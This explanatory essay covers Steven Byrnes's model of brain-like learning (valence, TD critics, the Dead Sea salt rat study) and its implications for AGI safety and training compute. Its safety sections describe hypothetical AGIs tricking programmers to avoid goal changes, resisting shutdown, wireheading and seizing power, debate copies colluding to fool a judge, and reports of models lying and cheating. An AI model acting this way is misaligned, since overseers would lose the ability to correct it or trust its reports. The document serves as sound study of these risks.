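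A Thought Assessor can connect thoughts to an innate reaction by learning to predict that reaction from the inputs it receives from many cortical neurons. Learning strengthens the inputs that improve the prediction and weakens the others. Once some of the neurons for "a scientist I admire saw my mistake" have predicted the reaction often enough, the thought alone can trigger it. The innate circuit needs only the prediction, which has the same form in every member of the species.

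Byrnes concludes that all desires ultimately depend on innate drives, including the desires that people associate with their better selves. A hunger striker's wish for freedom conflicts with hunger, but in his view both come from the Steering Subsystem, the wish for freedom less directly. He compares this with MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games from reward and would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. The comparison shows that a learner of this type needs some source of reward, but it does not show that all the human sources are in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

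### Deferring to the critic and overriding it

The man climbs the stairs for half a minute before anything good happens. He keeps going because the Steering Subsystem is in what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. It has no strong evidence of its own about whether the plan is good, so it uses the valence guess as the actual valence. When the man puts the sweater on, innate circuits detect warmth and soft fabric, and the Steering Subsystem switches to override mode. It then sets the valence based on what it detects instead of the guess.

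In symbols, let V(t) be the valence guess and A(t) the actual valence. The Thought Assessor learns to predict the actual valence a moment ahead, about 0.3 seconds in Byrnes's example, so its error is

A(t) − V(t−1)

In defer-to-predictor mode, A(t) equals V(t), and the error is V(t) − V(t−1), which is the TD error when there is no reward and γ = 1. In override mode, A(t) equals R, the valence that the Steering Subsystem computes itself. The error is then R − V(t−1), as in ordinary supervised learning with R as the correct answer. As long as the man's situation and thoughts stay the same, deferring produces no error, so a wrong prediction can last until an override corrects it.

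Byrnes illustrates such a correction with a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then it suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the Thought Assessors kept predicting danger until an innate circuit overrode them and shut the alarm off, and the mismatch retrained them. A single anecdote can't establish this explanation.

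In the worked example of TD learning, the error moved back one step per trial. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a person would have to take roughly ten million holidays before learning to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes argues that people learn faster than this because the critic's inputs include concepts that stay active over many steps. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active from the bus ride to the first bite, so a single lunch can teach the critic to value the bus ride.

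### The next reward or the sum of all rewards

When a reward arrives, the standard TD error is R + V(t) − V(t−1). Byrnes's switch leaves out V(t), so his critic learns to predict only the next override instead of the sum of all future rewards.

Suppose that a stubbed toe hurts at a rate of −1 per second. Without discounting, 20 seconds of pain sum to −20 and 40 seconds to −40. A switch gives −1 in both cases, because the next ground truth is −1. Byrnes prefers the switch because he doesn't remember the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't tell the two apart. Psychologists have similarly found that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end (the peak-end rule). But both are evidence about memory, and a critic could learn from the whole sum even if the person forgets how long the pain lasted.

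The recordings from dopamine neurons don't settle the question either. Each trial had one drop of juice, and the two rules produce the same errors if we treat each trial as a separate episode. Byrnes makes the same point about the Go program AlphaGo, which received a single reward at the end of each game. He thinks the brain probably follows neither rule exactly but is closer to the switch.

An animal with such a switch can still avoid later harm by thinking about it. Byrnes gives the example of a jelly bean that would taste good now but cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow. The next override would be the sweet taste, but he wouldn't eat the jelly bean because he would think about tomorrow, and that thought has a very negative valence. Foresight in his model therefore depends on the Thought Generator producing a thought of the consequence, whereas a standard critic could store the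 future harm in the jelly bean's value.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

An override can also occur before anything good or bad reaches the senses. The main example comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third signaled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

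The researchers then injected drugs that make the body react as if it lacked sodium, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. The researchers gave them the salty water again only after this test, and the rats now seemed to enjoy it.

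An ordinary TD critic can't explain this. It would have stored a low value for the lever, and the rats had no chance to learn a new value before they approached the lever. Adding the body's state as another input wouldn't help, since the critic had never learned how a sodium shortage changes the lever's value.

In Byrnes's model, the valence guess was still negative when the lever appeared. But another Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt, and the Steering Subsystem had information that the body needed sodium. An innate rule combined the two and overrode the guess with a positive valence. This works only because the scorecard has many entries, since a single number for value would not have preserved the information that the lever predicted salt.

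Robinson and Berridge argue instead that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, by combining what the animal has learned with its current bodily state. Both accounts predict the sudden approach, and Byrnes fitted his to a result he already knew. In other rats, the lever and the sodium shortage together increased a marker of neural activity in the ventral tegmental area by more than 450%, and by even more in part of the ventral striatum. This shows that dopamine regions were involved, but not whether a signal from the hypothalamus or brainstem overrode a prediction from the striatum.

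### A different map of the striatum

Byrnes's model assigns the actor and critic to different places from the map that has a ventral critic and a dorsal actor.

| | Ventral critic, dorsal actor | Byrnes's model |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Ventral striatum | Most of the striatum, dorsal and ventral |
| Actor | Dorsal striatum | Cortex |
| Model of the world | None in the standard version | Cortex, combined with the actor |
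| What the critic predicts | Sum of future rewards | Roughly the next override of valence |
| Other predictions | None | Many, mostly in parts of the amygdala, lateral septum and ventral striatum |

Byrnes treats the striatum as a critic, but he accepts that it also helps to choose between options that different parts of the cortex generate at the same time, which is close to the actor's job on the older map. His model has many predictors, so it divides labour much further than the PVLV model does.

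The experiments on the striatum give his map mixed support. Atallah and colleagues found that rats could learn a task while a drug blocked synaptic change in the dorsal striatum, which makes sense if the actor learns in the cortex. But the dorsal striatum is also part of Byrnes's critic, and the result leaves it without a clear role in learning that task. His map also doesn't easily explain why O'Doherty and colleagues found prediction errors in the dorsal striatum only when people made their own choices. Byrnes allows for smaller reinforcement learning systems with their own critics in the striatum, and one of those critics might evaluate only a person's own actions.

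### Revisions and outside assessments

Byrnes has often changed his mind about the anatomy. He has marked his 2021 post on phasic dopamine as containing important errors. In July 2024 he deleted a passage about dopamine and the loops that connect the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, because it was "mostly wrong". He also moved the pallidum, an output region of the basal ganglia, out of the Learning Subsystem. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw had persuaded him that there was another explanation for the results of a study he had cited as evidence for his specialised Thought Assessors. To his credit, he lists these corrections publicly. His account of the cycle of thoughts and valence stayed almost the same despite them, which suggests that it never depended much on the anatomical details he had cited for it.

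Byrnes has also become more careful about what he calls the brain's algorithm. When he finished the series, he wrote in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* that the safety-relevant parts of a brain-like AGI would have much in common with actor-critic reinforcement learning that uses a model of the world. He still uses the term loosely, for a brain that learns from good and bad outcomes and plans with what it knows, but in June 2026 he added that the brain's algorithms are probably too strange to meet the textbook definitions. For instance, textbooks usually assume that reward depends only on the situation and the action, while in his model it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

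The innate drives have the best experimental support. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which researchers made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells deep in the brain. There is also some evidence that the brain trains several predictors with separate signals. Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so a reward signal can depend on a comparison inside the brain.

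Much less evidence supports the way Byrnes connects these pieces. He writes that he has no very solid evidence for or against his claim that small groups of cells in the amygdala and nearby areas each predict a particular bodily reaction. He worked out how the two-mode circuit behaves by reasoning, without simulating it. His model also needs a mechanism that sometimes switches learning off. Otherwise, a phone alarm that interrupts someone's mathematics homework would change the value the brain assigns to the last step in the calculation. He suggests that pauses in the firing of certain cells in the striatum switch learning off.

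The Asterisk essay, whose author has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". According to the essay, testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and even then results would take more than a few years.

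## What the model implies for AGI safety and training compute

Byrnes expects the programmers of a brain-like AGI to write its Steering Subsystem by hand, with the same freedom as the engineer who sets the fixed critic in Barto's network. This subsystem would include the reward function, the code that scores how well things are going. The AGI's desires would develop from the subsystem's code and the AGI's experience. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series, Byrnes explains why it is hard to build an AGI with the motivations its designers intended.

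### Two ways to end up with the wrong goals

The designers may write the wrong reward function, a failure Byrnes calls outer misalignment. The function has to be something a computer can calculate, and nobody can turn "do what we mean", or a 700-page book on ethics, into code. Programmers therefore reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, a program trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it never lost. Giving a person a button to press whenever the AGI behaves well doesn't solve the problem, because the AGI might learn to force the person to press it.

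Some researchers try to avoid the problem by rewarding something easier to score. In one proposal, two copies of an AGI debate a question and the winner gets a reward of 1. A judge can always pick a winner, even when nobody knows the right answer and so nobody can write code that rewards it. Byrnes doubts that the copies would keep each other honest, since they might cooperate to manipulate the judge.

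A perfect reward function could still produce the wrong goals, which Byrnes calls inner misalignment. The valence guess comes from a learned critic, and many different critics would fit the same history of rewards. If the programmers punish every lie, the AGI might learn to dislike lying, or it might learn to dislike getting caught. When every past lie has been caught, the critics for these two dislikes make identical predictions until the AGI can lie undetected. An intelligent system also keeps having new ideas, and the critic has to evaluate them by their resemblance to old ones.

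The critic can also give credit to the wrong thing. In Byrnes's example, a woman called Tessa punches him, but he mistakes her for her twin, Jessa, and becomes nervous around Jessa. Another problem is that the concepts that define an AGI's goals may change. An AGI that wants to do what its owner wants may later discover that people have contradictory wishes, and it's unclear what its goal would then mean.

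Such errors can last a long time in Byrnes's model because the Steering Subsystem often defers to the valence guess. This wastes some effort when a rat overvalues a lever, but if an AGI overvalues escaping from its programmers, it may escape and leave them unable to correct it.

### Why an AGI might alter its own Steering Subsystem

Programmers routinely fix badly chosen rewards by training a system, seeing what it does, switching it off and editing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until an AGI is good enough at planning to treat the programmers as an obstacle. He imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to change its goals. The thought of letting her do so comes with a prediction that fewer people will be cured, so it gets a negative valence and the AGI drops it. The thought of tricking her gets a positive valence and persists, through the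 same cycle that made the man put on his sweater.

Resisting changes, avoiding shutdown and acquiring money would help an AGI achieve almost any long-term goal, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes doesn't think that every intelligent system must behave this way. People care about how they act now as well as about the future, and he thinks a brain-like AGI could too.

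In the Dead Sea salt experiment, a sodium shortage immediately changed how rats responded to a lever. Programmers could similarly change an AGI's desires by altering how its Steering Subsystem combines signals. That would make the Steering Subsystem an obvious target for an AGI that wanted to protect its goals. Byrnes compares this means of control to a car's steering wheel, but he accepts that an AGI with long-term goals would want to take control itself.

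An AGI might also hack the Steering Subsystem to give itself the highest possible valence, which researchers call wireheading. Byrnes argues that if the critic learned to predict reward perfectly, it would give this plan a very high value, and the AGI would carry it out. But if the critic's predictions were imperfect, the AGI would be inner-misaligned by definition. He concludes that better predictions are not always desirable, and that designers need to prevent the critic from learning to value wireheading highly.

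Byrnes thinks that wireheading is possible but not inevitable. He has read about the effects of cocaine but is mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it, because his critic learns much more from experience than from reading. An AGI could likewise know that a hack would raise its valence without wanting to do it. If it did want to, it would probably not remain passive and harmless. It could foresee that people would switch it off and repair it, so it would have a reason to seize control of its power supply first.

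Safety would therefore depend on the AGI learning to want people to stay in control while it is still too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. The examples of programs that exploit their rewards are real, but Byrnes's account of an AGI that can interfere with its learning rests on reasoning about how a planner would behave, and no experiment on a brain-like AGI can check it yet.

### Controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts

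Byrnes describes two broad approaches. For a controlled AGI, the designers decide what it should want, such as designing a better solar cell without side effects, and use rewards and other tools to give it that goal. For a social-instinct AGI, they work out which innate drives make people kind or fair, edit those drives, and install them in the AGI's Steering Subsystem. They would then trust the process that produced its goals without choosing each goal themselves. He recommends working on both approaches, but he is more hopeful about social instincts because humans show that these instincts can work at least some of the time.

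A loving upbringing would not be enough to make an AGI safe. Some people who raised wolves or chimpanzees with great affection have lost limbs when the animals attacked them. A child responds to affection because of its innate drives, but an AGI would have only the drives its programmers had written. Copying human drives exactly would be unwise, since they include spite and a lust for power. Byrnes thinks separate circuits produce compassion and the enjoyment of others' misfortune, so designers could strengthen the first and remove the second, though with side effects he can't yet predict.

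In 2025 Byrnes proposed two drives that might explain much of human kindness. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when others feel good and bad when others suffer. Approval Reward makes a person feel good when others think well of them, even when those others are absent, because the person can imagine their reactions. He thinks pride and the wish to live up to one's principles develop from this.

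Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are each dangerous alone. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because that would give them great pleasure. Approval Reward could restrain it by making it proud of respecting people's wishes. But an AGI that wanted only approval might lie to people, or alter their brains so that they adored it. Byrnes argues that some weighting of the two drives should avoid both outcomes, but says he doesn't know which.

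He is also unsure whether pride would survive a large imbalance of power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be certain that nobody would catch it. But he points out that people sometimes try to live up to the standards of a fictional character, who can't catch them. He suspects that only some forms of pride would last.

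Someone would also have to write the reward function's code, which would need to detect what other people feel even though the AGI would learn its concept of a person from scratch. Human brains seem to start from innate detectors for faces, voices and touch, and Byrnes thinks ordinary machine learning could supply similar ones. These detectors would have to make the AGI care about people without making it care equally about teddy bears. His current favourite plan is to build an AGI that enjoys working out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and explaining it to people. He expects this plan to fail, but thinks the others he knows of are worse.

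### The objection from language models

Many researchers think that large language models have already weakened this argument. If someone asks Claude to fix a memory leak in a file, it doesn't usually delete the file, even though that would remove the leak. Nobody had to write a reward function that defined common sense to get this behavior.

Byrnes agrees that today's models are mostly nice, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he attributes this to how they learn. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict human text. If the next letter is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context, so it copies what it observes. By contrast, a person who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they want some. A brain-like AGI would learn facts about people in the same way, and would have no reason to copy their kindness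 unless its reward function gave it one.

He illustrates the importance of imitation with invented numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing the proof, and a model trained on human text might have a 0.1% probability. Reinforcement learning might then raise this to 30%. On these numbers, imitation raises the probability by 47 orders of magnitude and reinforcement learning by about two and a half. Most of the model's competence would come from human behaviour, and the model would also acquire human habits and desires.

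Byrnes thinks this protection weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning. Developers who reward a model for nice answers can't tell whether it will stay nice or is waiting for a chance to misbehave. If they reward it for solving a problem by any means, they may favour cheating.

His evidence for this is limited. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat much more than the previous generation. Some of the early training tasks also had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and he expects developers to fix those. He doesn't know whether they could ever make a model more competent without making it at all more likely to scheme.

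Byrnes also claims that imitation limits what language models can do. In the tenth post, he writes that, unlike human societies, they can't really work things out beyond what humans already know. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, and that no further training will turn them into a superintelligence. He doesn't argue for this prediction there, and he accepts that he could be wrong. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

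Byrnes's warning doesn't depend on this prediction. If developers do turn language models into a superintelligence, he expects them to rely much more on rewarding success and much less on human text, which would weaken the protection that imitating humans provides. The safety problems he expects from brain-like AGI could then arise even if nobody copies the brain.

### The computation in a human lifetime

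How soon anyone could train a brain-like AGI depends partly on how much computation it needs. In 2020, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation that a brain performs while growing up. She used a figure close to the median estimate in a report by Joe Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

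10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At 2019 prices, this would have cost about $10 million. A thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, if they divided the work perfectly.

Cotra then multiplied the total by a factor for how inefficient machines are compared with brains. She centred this factor on 1,000, while Byrnes argued in 2021 that it should be well below 1. The table shows how much the result changes with this factor, using 0.01 as an example of a low value.

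| Inefficiency factor | Operations | Cost at 2019 prices | Time on a thousand chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10²⁷ | $10 billion | 32 years |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | $10 million | 12 days |
| 0.01 | 10²² | $100,000 | 3 hours |

Cotra chose a high factor partly because existing models need so much data, and partly because human inventions often use far more energy than their biological counterparts. Byrnes replies that the second argument counts the same inefficiency twice. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second might use 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts, so the machine would already be 10,000 times less energy-efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 would give 200 megawatts for one simulated brain.

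He argues for a factor below 1 because a programmer doesn't have to simulate neurons. Suppose 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around a loop. A computer could simulate every cell and connection, or it could calculate the same rhythm with a single sine function. Some circuits have shortcuts like this, but it's much less clear that the cortex does.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. It didn't fit what researchers knew about training deep neural networks, and it implied that someone could already have trained transformative AI. Byrnes answers both objections by supposing that the brain uses a different algorithm that nobody has discovered. His conclusion depends on four assumptions:

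1. Human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm.
2. That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
3. People could understand it, but nobody does yet.
4. People will eventually discover it and use it to build transformative AI, before another method gets there.

If all four hold, Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25% chance that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of the discovery, at less than $10 million per system. Deep learning took about seven years to get from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to the language model GPT-2, and much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. After many smaller experiments, he expects one or two full training runs to be enough.

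Byrnes presented this as a conditional argument and said he didn't fully believe the assumptions. One commenter objected that the conclusion depends mostly on those assumptions, especially the third and fourth. The commenter added that the argument also requires researchers to find the brain's algorithm before they succeed by other routes, which already receive far more effort. Byrnes agreed and added this condition to the post.

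Another commenter criticised Byrnes's worst-case assumption that an AGI must learn from one experience at a time. The commenter asked whether ten copies of a child's mind could spend an hour on ten different activities and a programmer could then combine what they learned into one mind. The commenter argued that we can't tell from animals whether this is possible, because they can't split and merge. Game-playing programs already learn from thousands of games at once. Byrnes accepted that parallel experience would help, but he didn't know whether it would shorten 30 years of learning to 15 or to 2. Some subjects have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

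Chips must also exchange data quickly enough. Judging by a benchmark of this speed, the supercomputers of 2015 were slightly too slow to simulate a brain in real time. But in the benchmark, almost every message travels between chips, while most of the brain's connections are short. Byrnes estimated that dividing a brain among 400 chips would cut the traffic between them to about a thousandth of the benchmark's figure.

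### What larger training runs show

In 2024, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is 38 times the anchor. That model didn't transform the world, so an inefficiency factor of 1 was too low for deep learning at the time. This fits Cotra's higher factor, although in 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

Byrnes can accept all of this, because his low factor applies to an algorithm that Meta didn't use. He can also point out that a child learns to reason with far less computation than a language model, if Carlsmith's estimate is right. But this defence means that no language model, however large, can count as evidence against his estimate, and nobody can test the estimate directly until someone finds the brain's algorithm.

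Byrnes has made his estimate more extreme since 2021. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI, using a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. The cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card, so the AGI would have to use far less than a byte per synapse. Byrnes bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes, and doesn't defend it in that essay.

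If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and governments that monitored only the largest data centres would miss most of them. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes continued progress with language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

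Computation would then hardly delay brain-like AGI, and its arrival would depend mainly on when someone discovered the algorithm. In the 2026 edition of his series, Byrnes expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come sooner or later than that.
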